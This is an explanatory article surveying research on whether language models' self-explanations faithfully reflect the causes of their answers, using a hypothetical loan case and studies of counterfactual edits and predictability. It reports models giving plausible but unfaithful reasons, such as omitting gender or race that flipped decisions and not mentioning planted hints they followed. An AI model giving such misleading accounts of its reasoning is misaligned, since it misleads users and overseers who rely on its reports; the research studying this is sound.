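# Can language models explain their own reasoning, and what would people need to see to trust them?

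## What it means for a language model to explain an answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Developers train it on very large collections of human writing, and people use it to answer questions, draft documents, write software and support decisions in fields such as medicine, law and lending. A user can ask the model why it gave a particular answer, and it will nearly always reply fluently. Such a reply is a self-explanation, which is any text in which a model gives reasons for its own answer. Researchers dispute how much a self-explanation reveals about the computation behind the answer. The dispute matters most when someone will act on the answer or be affected by it.

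### From prompt to answer

The model's software splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The network transforms these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer updates a token's list using information from the tokens before it. The intermediate lists are called activations. The network uses the final layer's list for the last token to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software selects either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for each further token in the reply.

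The procedure leaves no written record of what mattered. The arithmetic that made one answer more probable than another exists only as activations, and those numbers come without labels. When the user types "why?", the question goes at the end of the conversation, and the network starts another series of rounds on a longer text, which now includes the original prompt, the answer and the request. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the two stages with formulas that amount to this:

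answer ~ P(answer | prompt)

explanation ~ P(explanation | prompt, answer)

The sign ~ means "drawn from" and the bar means "given". In the second line, the answer is already part of the input, so the model continues a text that contains it, much as an outsider could write reasons for someone else's decision. But in the usual network design, later rounds can use the activations for the earlier text. These may give the model privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks, though the procedure doesn't force the explanation to use that information.

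*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the answer and the explanation as outputs of two separate functions. Unobserved influences, such as the model's general tendencies and the randomness of selection, affect each function. For instance, a habit of citing respectable reasons could shape the explanation without affecting the answer.

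### Who gives the account, and when

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and can use while forming it. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give the example of a sum about John, who has five apples and gives two away. The model first writes out that 5 − 2 = 3 and only then gives its answer. For this case Sun's formulas run in the other order:

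reasoning ~ P(reasoning | prompt)

answer ~ P(answer | prompt, reasoning)

The reasoning is now part of the input from which the network computes the answer, so it can contribute to that computation. But the input also includes the prompt, and the network may compute the answer directly from that, whatever the reasoning contains. As Sun recounts, researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to improve performance on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, and their value as explanations is a separate matter.

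An after-the-fact explanation is a self-explanation that the model writes after giving its answer. It can't have influenced the answer, but it may still correctly describe what did, as a driver may correctly report afterwards why she braked. It can be ordinary prose, a list of the words in the prompt that weighed most, or a claim about a changed case. Agarwal and colleagues use the film review "The movie was boring but visually ok", about which a model might write that replacing "boring" with "great" would have turned its verdict from negative to positive. Anyone can check such a claim by making the replacement and running the model again. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking for an explanation in the original prompt may itself change the answer.

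An expert explanation comes from people who have studied the model with tests or internal measurements. They may delete words from the prompt and measure how far the probability of the answer falls, inspect activations, or build a simpler model that imitates the original. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, warns against calling the imitation an explanation. In the philosophy of science, an explanation is usually a statement of something's causes, and a simplified model is a tool for arriving at one. A short list of rules could reproduce most of a lender's refusals and still work by different steps than the lender's system. Experts can therefore be wrong about a model too, and their accounts need the same checks as the model's own.

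### Good reasons and actual causes

Someone who asks a model "why?" may want a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the answer right, or a causal explanation, which states what led the model to produce it. Another example from Agarwal and colleagues is the equation 2x + 5 = 15. Subtracting 5 from both sides and dividing by 2 proves that x = 5, whether the model worked through those steps or the same exercise appeared in its training data. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can also answer wrongly and give an accurate account of what led it there. A pupil learning algebra mainly needs the justification, while someone who suspects discrimination behind a refusal needs the causal explanation.

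*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations, terms that much later work has adopted. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces human readers, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output. Asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, because a reader who could recognise the true reasoning would not need the explanation. Scoring explanations against the correct answers has a similar problem, because it brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done.

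A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful to the computation that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would learn to accept outputs when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights contained no true information about how the system produced its output.

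The plausibility of an explanation depends on the reader. Technical terms may persuade a layperson to accept a diagnosis even when a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning at once. Language models can give fairly plausible explanations with little special effort. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to training on human writing and to later training that rewards replies human raters find coherent. An explanation can resemble human writing and seem coherent without matching the computation that produced the answer.

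Faithfulness is harder to achieve, and it comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the network did, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### What counts as a cause

The phrase "reasoning process" remains vague, and Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard account of what it means for a model. Much of the later research focuses on the causes of the model's answer, which experiments can investigate, and treats an explanation as faithful if it names those causes.

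Roughly, X caused Y if changing X alone would have changed Y. This test comes from philosophy and statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the interventionist idea behind it, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl each developed into a precise theory. Changing X alone is called an intervention. The altered case, or the answer the model would have given in it, is called a counterfactual.

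The word "alone" matters because two things can change together without one causing the other. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, so low readings predict storms well, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Woodward's version therefore requires that the intervention fix X completely, affect Y only through X, share no hidden cause with Y, and leave Y's other causes as they were. Giving a patient a drug fails the second requirement if she recovers because taking any pill cheers her up, since the intervention then affects her recovery by a route other than the drug.

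Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, write do(X = x) for the act of setting X to the value x. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases in which X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to x in every case. The two can point in opposite directions. In their example of a drug trial, the raw totals suggest that the drug harms recovery, because men and women differ both in how often they took it and in how often they recover. Once the calculation allows for sex, giving the drug to everyone yields a recovery rate of 83.2% and giving it to no one 78.2%, an effect of 5 percentage points in the drug's favour. For a language model the same subtraction reads:

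effect of a factor = P(answer | do(factor present)) − P(answer | do(factor absent))

This method suits language models better than patients in one respect, because a researcher can submit a prompt twice, changing a single detail, while a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. But Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and that an edit as slight as removing a comma can change the output. Researchers therefore compare rates over many runs or many cases, and they need control edits that should make no difference.

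### A constructed loan example

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. The model refuses an applicant and, when a loan officer asks why, writes "low income". An analyst submits the same application many times and finds that the model refuses it in 80% of runs. She then raises only the income. Next, she restores the income and changes only the postcode.

| Version of the application | Refusal rate | Effect of the original detail |
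|---|---|---|
| As the applicant wrote it | 80% | |
| Higher income, all else the same | 78% | 80 − 78 = 2 points |
| Different postcode, all else the same | 30% | 80 − 30 = 50 points |

With 1,000 runs of each version, chance alone could easily produce a gap of three points, so the analyst could not distinguish the effect of income from zero. The effect of the postcode is far too large for chance to explain.

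The stated reason is plausible, because the applicant's income is low and lenders do refuse people for that reason. It may also be a sound justification, if the bank's rules exclude incomes at that level. But it is unfaithful as a causal explanation, because it names a factor that had almost no effect on the decision and omits the one that mostly determined it.

A single explanation might be a fluke, since the wording also varies from run to run. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) generalizes the comparison by estimating, for each concept in a question, its causal effect on the answer and how often the model's explanations cite it as an influence. Faithfulness is how closely the two sets of scores align. The measure also detects explanations that cite concepts with no influence. An explanation that listed income, postcode, age, job and spelling would include the true cause without helping the applicant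 identify it, so Cheah and colleagues also require that an explanation leave out factors that had no influence. In a real experiment similar to the loan case, Rastogi (2026) supplied the fact that a model had called missing and asked again, with mixed results (*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*).

The numbers in the table concern only this applicant, and income might matter a good deal for people from other postcodes. Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause when another factor is enough to produce the same result. If heavy debts were enough for a refusal by themselves, raising the income would change nothing, even if low income would have been enough without the debts. That mistake is less likely here, because refusals fall to 30% while the low income is still on the form, so low income is not enough by itself. The figures also don't show whether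 the postcode acts as a stand-in for default rates, for ethnicity or for something else. To find out, the analyst would have to intervene inside the network, perhaps with a causal abstraction, a simple causal model whose variables match parts of the network.

### Why a false explanation can be worse than none

People who rely on a model take a risk. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) also uses credit scoring as an illustration. The loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks being denied a loan she deserves. Each trusts the system to do something specific, which the paper calls a contract. The officer might trust it to predict defaults accurately, and the applicant might trust it to base its decision on her finances and ignore her address.

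Warranted trust means relying on a system to a degree that matches how reliable it is for the task. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues add that the reliability must cause the trust. If users trust an accurate system because of its polished interface, their trust is unwarranted, because it would stay just as high if the accuracy collapsed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate, in the sense that it fits the system, without being warranted. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues propose testing for warranted trust with an intervention in which researchers measure users' trust, make the model better or worse, and measure the trust again.

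In the loan example, the words "low income" have the same effect as the polished interface. The officer relies on the system more because she reads a reason she might have given herself, although the words carry no information about how the system decides. The same words could appear if the bank replaced the system with a fairer or worse one. Without an explanation, she would know that she didn't understand how the system decides, and she might check its refusals against other evidence. The false explanation removes her motive to check. It also misdirects the applicant, who may spend a year raising her income to improve her chances by two points, and it gives anyone looking for discrimination a reason to look elsewhere.

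Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the program's actual reasoning, that "may be the worst-case scenario". This argument assumes that readers take an explanation as an account of what caused the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that decision-makers instead treat self-explanations as arguments to examine. An unfaithful explanation would do less harm to an officer who did so, but she would still learn nothing about the postcode.

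Researchers who accept these distinctions disagree about where a faithful account should come from. Sceptics think self-explanations are stories told after the fact, with no reliable link to what caused the answer. Others think self-explanations already contain some real information about those causes, and that training can add more. A third group would leave the task to experts, who can test the model and measure its internals without relying on its self-explanations.

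## The case that self-explanations are stories told after the fact

Sceptics point out that a model trained on human writing can give a convincing reason for almost any answer, whether or not it has information about what caused that answer. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone makes up an account of causes or facts without intending to deceive. Sceptics see self-explanations as much like confabulations, true only when the reason that sounded right happens to be the real one.

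### A second run of the same process

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model composes an explanation of its earlier output in the same way it composed the output. A real explanation would draw on facts about the mechanism that produced the output, such as the training data, the weights set in training or the activations. If the model can't draw on those facts while writing the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may make the answer more coherent, but the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism.

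Sarkar calls a language model's explanation of its own answer an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. It may be correct, and it may help a reader think the answer through, but it has no more authority than the answer. His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were. That reply added no evidence, because it came from the same source as the cases.

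Sarkar contrasts exoplanations with the results of tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The general-purpose versions of these tools don't look inside the network either, but their results are tied to the model because they alter the input many times and record how the output changes. A self-explanation involves no such test, and Sarkar's argument is hard to dispute on that point. The claim that a self-explanation can't reflect the mechanism behind the output is easier to challenge, because it depends on the model having no access to the relevant facts. The activations for earlier text usually remain available, so the model may have access to some of them.

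Herrewijnen and colleagues use Sarkar's argument as one of three reasons for calling self-explanations "questionably faithful". Another is that explaining should be separate from deciding, but asking for reasons before the answer can change the decision. The third is that models tend to flatter users, invent facts and reproduce biases, any of which can lead to a coherent but misleading explanation. This last reason shows how a false explanation could arise but doesn't establish how often that happens.

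Herrewijnen and colleagues also distrust the usual tests of faithfulness, which delete the words that an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. A model may still label a film review as positive after every emotive word has been deleted, because it relies on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer because the altered text looks strange. An unchanged label is some evidence against the explanation, but a refusal is weak evidence either way. This objection weakens the sceptics' evidence as well as their opponents', so they treat faithfulness as an open question.

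### The extension to chains of thought

Sarkar's argument is weaker for chains of thought, because they can influence the answer. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They require the reasoning to be sound by the standards of the task, the steps to matter causally (replacing one with its opposite would change the answer), and the text to disclose all the relevant causes.

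A model's written reasoning can read well without showing how the model reached its answer. Models that follow a hint planted in the prompt often don't mention it. A model may also write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value, 13, in a later step without comment. It must have computed 13 in some way that the text leaves out. In another example, researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working, and the model still gives 12 as the square root of 144.

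Barez and colleagues trace such cases to the design of the network, which processes information along many routes at once. Several routes can lead to the same answer, and when researchers block one, another sometimes takes over. A single sequence of sentences can describe only part of this, so Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought insufficient as an explanation. It isn't necessary either, since researchers can investigate causes in other ways, such as intervening on activations.

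Many specialists still treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and about a quarter presented the technique as a way of making models interpretable. The figure is approximate because the classifier agreed with the researchers' reading on 83 of the 100 papers they checked.

The argument from parallel routes is limited, because an incomplete account can still name the cause that someone needs to know. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought needn't match the computation step for step. They also discuss the view that written steps help models solve hard problems. If so, faithfulness has to be judged task by task.

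### Asking for the smallest change

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), Madsen, Chandar and Reddy ran an early test of whether a model can show what would change its answer. They asked the model to edit a text so that its own answer would flip, then gave it the edited text in a new session to see whether it did. They also had the model list the words it needed for its answer, then blanked out those words to see whether it could still answer. Results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model could edit film reviews so that its verdict flipped, but it did poorly at this on the other tasks. Later work, including *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), has reused the method.

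A model can pass the flipping test by changing far more than it needs to. If a bank told a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of ten million, it would probably be right, but she would learn nothing about the decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether models could find the smallest change that works. They used three simple prediction tasks with two to four factors each. In one, the model used a house's area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether it cost more than $1.5 million. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so they could run every model on all of them and find exactly where its answer flipped.

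They put the request to seven models in two ways, and Mayne and colleagues report these averages:

| Result | Asked for a change that flips the answer | Asked for the smallest such change |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that flipped the answer (income task) | 97% | 36% |
| Edits that were exactly the smallest possible (all tasks) | 3% | 15% |

Models made larger changes than necessary when they weren't asked to keep them small. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one above the price threshold, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to alter their own answers.

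The researchers checked other possible explanations for the failures. Unstable answers didn't explain them, at least for the Llama model they examined, since 91% of its failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Difficulty with measuring distance didn't explain them either, because o3 identified the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials and still did badly. The models seemed not to attempt self-prediction. In 30 chains of thought from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found no case in which it tried to work out how it would respond to the edited input. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

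These models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models do much better on the easier test. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to make small edits to a text that would change their own answers. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across all their settings, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

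The two studies are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits stayed to the original text but didn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked. Their task also requires less self-knowledge. Anyone who reads English can guess that replacing "dull" with "engaging" will make a classifier more likely to label a review positive. Madsen and colleagues made the same point in 2024, noting that a model that imitates human judgement well enough, both when classifying and when editing, could pass without any self-knowledge. General knowledge helps much less with house prices, because it doesn't include the floor area at which a particular model changes its answer.

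In one prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the key words first and then edit only those. This made explanations more plausible but not reliably more faithful. When the largest Qwen model edited film reviews, the share of edits on words that human annotators had marked as important rose from 54% to 60%, but the share of edits that flipped the answer fell from 94% to 83%.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found a practical remedy for edits that fail to change the model's answer. They had the model generate many candidate edits, ran it again on each one, and kept those that changed its answer. A user can rely on the resulting explanation, but its reliability comes from this check.

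### Whether the stated reasons account for the answer

Most people who ask "why?" expect a list of reasons, and researchers can test a list too. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models match clients to financial advisors and rate the riskiness of prompts. Each model also named the three factors that had influenced it most. The researchers then measured two things about every factor:

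necessity = how often the answer changes when only this factor changes

sufficiency = how often the answer survives when this factor stays and the other changeable details go

In the advisor task, 57.6% of responses left out a factor that scored higher on necessity than one of the three the model had named, and 58.1% left out one that scored higher on sufficiency. The corresponding rates in the risk task were 25.8% and 8.9%, but each of those prompts contained only three or four risk factors, so a model had little opportunity to leave one out. This strict test compares the weakest named factor with the strongest of about fifteen others, and each score rests on three runs, so chance alone would produce some apparent omissions.

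Of the 18 client details, the ones models listed most often were generally the ones that mattered most. GPT-5.4 also left out fewer important factors when it reasoned for longer before answering. On the sufficiency measure in the advisor task, the share of its responses with omissions fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. A list may therefore give a fair idea of what a model generally relies on but still be wrong about a particular client. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, by Admoni, Amir and colleagues, likewise reports that the features driving an answer often differ from those its explanation emphasizes.

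Choosing factors in advance doesn't work for free-form prose. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, propose a test that lets the model itself fill in what its explanation leaves open. The model answers a question and explains the answer. It then receives the explanation and writes other inputs to which the same explanation could apply. Finally it answers those, and the researchers compare the new answers with the original one. An explanation is sufficient if

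P(answer | original input) ≈ average of P(answer | other input), over inputs that fit the explanation

In the loan example, the model gave "low income" as the reason for the refusal. It might then write ten applications from people on low incomes in various postcodes. If it approved most of them, low income alone could not explain the refusal, even going by the model's own examples of low income.

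Explanations were generally insufficient on this test, and larger or more accurate models did little better. Nguyen and colleagues consider the setting favourable because the model chooses the other inputs itself. They also prove that an explanation that doesn't completely settle the answer can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, if every low-income applicant to this bank lived in the same postcode, "low income" would predict refusals well. A low score doesn't make an explanation false, because a brief reason can be true but incomplete.

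### Reports that shift with wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether a model's self-reports change when only the language around it changes. He gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 to 7. It could also use a tool described as resetting its "internal processing state" and relieving strain. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete.

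After using a tool described as soothing, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A tool described neutrally as a status check lowered ratings much less. This comparison was needed because a model might use any tool when its rating is at a peak and about to fall anyway. For GPT-5.1, however, the difference between the two tools could have been due to chance. The soothing description produced the full effect even when the tool returned a neutral message. Szeider then told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings, while Claude stopped using the tool.

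These ratings describe a state and give no reasons for an answer, so they bear on self-explanations only indirectly. Szeider also points out that the reports might be faithful. A patient who reports less pain after taking a sugar pill may really be in less pain, and the description could likewise have changed something inside the model, which the rating then reflected. His data can't show whether this happened. Either way, a report that things are going better is poor evidence that they are.

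### The comparison with people

A common reply is that people explain themselves no better. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their best-known study, passers-by judged the quality of articles of clothing laid out in a row, including identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the item on the far right, and with the stockings they preferred it to the item on the far left by almost four to one. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked.

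Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by picking a cause that seems plausible. These explanations are right when the real cause is a plausible one. Madsen and colleagues suggest something very similar about models that imitate human judgement.

Choice-blindness experiments show that people will give reasons for choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one instead. The volunteers noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily explained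 why they had chosen the face they were now holding, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

Neither result shows how often everyday human explanations are wrong, because the researchers chose situations in which hardly anyone would think of the real cause, or in which someone had tampered with the evidence. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of one supporting experiment found that its participants had some access to the causes of their judgements. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

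The comparison with people does refute one version of the sceptical argument, which says that an explanation must report the underlying mechanism. By that standard people could never explain themselves, since nobody reports the activity of their neurons. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes this argument in defence of language models. Sarkar himself observes that people's explanations of their behaviour rarely mention the brain and usually serve their purpose. A more reasonable standard is that an explanation should name the factor that made the difference, such as the postcode in a loan decision. The shoppers didn't meet this standard, and neither did the models in many of the tests above. People's failure to meet it doesn't make a model's explanation any more reliable.

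Human explanations also have support that doesn't depend on introspection. People can often guess each other's motives because they have similar minds and lives, and they remember some of what they considered at the time. They also commit themselves to the reasons they give. A loan officer who says she refused an applicant because of a low income implies that she would have approved a similar applicant who earned more. Colleagues can hold her to that, and she has a reputation to protect. Follow-up work on choice blindness suggests that even a mistaken reason can influence later choices, because people later tended to prefer the face they had been misled into thinking they chose. Commitment therefore makes a reason a better guide to what someone will do next, even if the reason doesn't accurately explain what they did before.

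Little of this carries over to a language model automatically. Within one conversation, a stated reason stays in the input and can influence later answers. In a new conversation the model typically starts without it, and it loses no reputation if it decides the next case on other grounds. Whether a model behaves as though committed therefore has to be measured. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) examines whether a model's explanation is both plausible and connected to the structure of its behaviour. The smallest-change test amounts to a test of commitment, and the models Mayne and colleagues studied mostly failed it. A bank could make the commitment by promising to reconsider any applicant who removes the stated obstacle, but the applicant would then be relying on the bank rather than the model.

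### What the argument proves

Nothing in the way a language model produces text guarantees that its self-explanations are faithful. The same process can produce an explanation that gives the true cause of an answer or one that is merely plausible, and readers can't tell which they have by how convincing it sounds.

Faithful self-explanation would be impossible only if information about the causes of an answer were missing when the model writes its explanation, or were unable to affect the words. Sarkar assumes the information is missing but doesn't demonstrate it. The experiments don't demonstrate it either, because they show how often models fail under particular conditions, and some of the explanations they tested were accurate. For instance, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the explanations of the best-performing models corrected roughly a third of an observer's wrong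 predictions about what those models would do. Nguyen and colleagues could also predict from a model's activations which of its explanations would score highest and lowest for sufficiency, so the network contains some information related to how good its explanations are.

Barez and colleagues say it remains open whether the barrier is fundamental, and Mayne and colleagues say the same about self-prediction. Mayne and colleagues add that standard training never rewards a model for correctly predicting its behavior in a separate conversation. Failing their test therefore doesn't show whether a model is incapable of learning to do this or just hasn't been trained to.

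## The case that self-explanations carry real information and can be trained to carry more

Defenders of self-explanations can accept that faithfulness isn't guaranteed. They ask how much an explanation helps an observer and whether training can make it more helpful.

### A test based on prediction

In the loan example, an observer who believed the stated reason, low income, would expect the model to approve a similar applicant who earned more. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* generalizes this idea into a test that counts an explanation as faithful to the extent that reading it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. Researchers call the observer's success at these predictions simulatability. Harry Mayne, one of the paper's two lead authors, also led the smallest-change study, so some of the best evidence on both sides comes from the same researcher.

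Earlier tests were becoming less useful. Researchers would plant a cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and check whether a model that followed the cue reported doing so. In an informal summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues write that leading models no longer follow such cues the way older ones did, and that Anthropic dropped the test for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. But even a model that ignores every planted cue has to change its answer when relevant facts change, so an observer can always try to predict those changes.

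The model under study, called the reference model, reads a description of a patient, for example, and answers whether the patient has heart disease and why. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same dataset whose description differs in one or two details. Five predictor models each guess the reference model's answer about the second patient, once after seeing only the first case and its answer, and once after seeing the explanation as well. The reference model then answers the second case, and the researchers score both guesses against that answer.

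The cases came from seven datasets. Three were medical, and the others concerned staff leaving a company, incomes in the 1994 US census, a bank's marketing campaign and dilemmas for self-driving cars. The researchers preferred existing records to edits of their own because edits can create impossible people. When they changed one concept at a time, as *Walk the Talk?* does, they got an executive on entry-level pay and a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after forty. However, the staff records are synthetic, and a program generated the car dilemmas.

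The paper's measure is normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 84% with them, the gain is (0.84 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.20, which means the explanations removed a fifth of the errors. A rise from 50% to 54% would give only 0.08, because there were more errors to remove. A gain of 1 means explanations make prediction perfect, 0 means they don't help, and a negative number means they make prediction worse.

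### What the predictors gained

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases. On average, every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible improvement. By the same measure, gains ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for one of the smaller Gemma models.

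Very small models explained themselves worst, but above a modest size the quality of explanations showed no clear trend with size. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. In the Qwen family, the explanations written for users helped more than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long. The paper suggests that the extra length made the relevant points harder to find.

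Perhaps any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors as much. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the same case. They used the three strongest models of each family. The figures are normalized gains:

| Family of the model predicted | With its own explanations | With another family's explanations |
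|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a junior saleswoman would soon leave her employer. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had only just joined, while Claude's emphasized that her pay was low for her age and education. In the second version, she had been there for three to five years and held a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' new answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and both wrong when they read the other model's.

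This margin is the result's strongest evidence against Sarkar's claim that self-explanations have no connection to the mechanism behind an answer. If a model's explanation were only what any competent writer would say to defend the answer, it shouldn't matter which model wrote it. The paper attributes the margin to privileged access. Mayne and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that models learn facts about their own habits during training.

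The same table also contains evidence for the sceptics' view. Explanations by outsiders, who knew nothing about the reference model except its answer, provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The predictors could therefore have learned most of what they did from anyone who could think of good reasons for the answer.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

The paper calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 5% to 15% of cases across models, including about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the leading commercial models. The count may include cases that were hard to predict, where the predictors would have guessed wrong even without the explanation.

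In the best-known example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. Each group consists of two doctors, an executive and one other person. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained, without mentioning gender, that both options would kill four people and that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which spared the four women in the car and killed four men. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reversed its choice in the same way, after saying that a car shouldn't take active measures to harm people.

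The main experiment took only one answer per model for each version of a case, so a single reversal could be chance. Chance is less likely when two models reverse in the same direction, although the researchers picked this example for its clarity. If the reversals are stable, the stated principle was at most part of the cause, because it applied equally to both versions but the choice changed with the victims' gender.

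Despite such cases, the paper found little sign that models generally hide their use of sensitive characteristics. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the second person differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The exceptions could still matter a great deal to the people concerned. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000, and its long explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. It gave the opposite answer for a black, divorced woman whose record was otherwise the same.

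The averages also combine very different results across topics. Explanations removed 43% of the predictors' errors in the diabetes task but only 6% in the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse, and for one model they increased errors by 30%.

### From better predictions to causes

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's other decisions without naming the cause of the one it explains. Suppose the bank's model refuses most low earners, but refused this applicant because of her postcode. "Low income" would be a false explanation of her refusal, but it would still score well on the paper's measure because it helps predict many other decisions. The measure shows that explanations carry information about a model's general policy, which is useful to an auditor checking how the model treats applicants as a group. To find out why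 this applicant was refused, someone has to change her application one detail at a time. Many pairs in the study differed in two details at once, so a correct prediction on those pairs doesn't reveal which detail mattered.

Part of the gain may have even less to do with what caused the model's answers. Without explanations, the predictors expected too much change. When the reference model gave the same answer to both cases, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations. The paper counts this in the explanations' favour because they corrected a real error. But any text that makes the first answer look well supported could persuade a predictor to stick with it, whether or not it gives the model's own reasons.

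Explanations also helped the better predictors less. The two most accurate gained about 5 percentage points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The better predictors had fewer errors to fix, and explanations removed a smaller share of those errors, a little under a quarter compared with about a third for the others. An expert who already knows a model well might gain even less.

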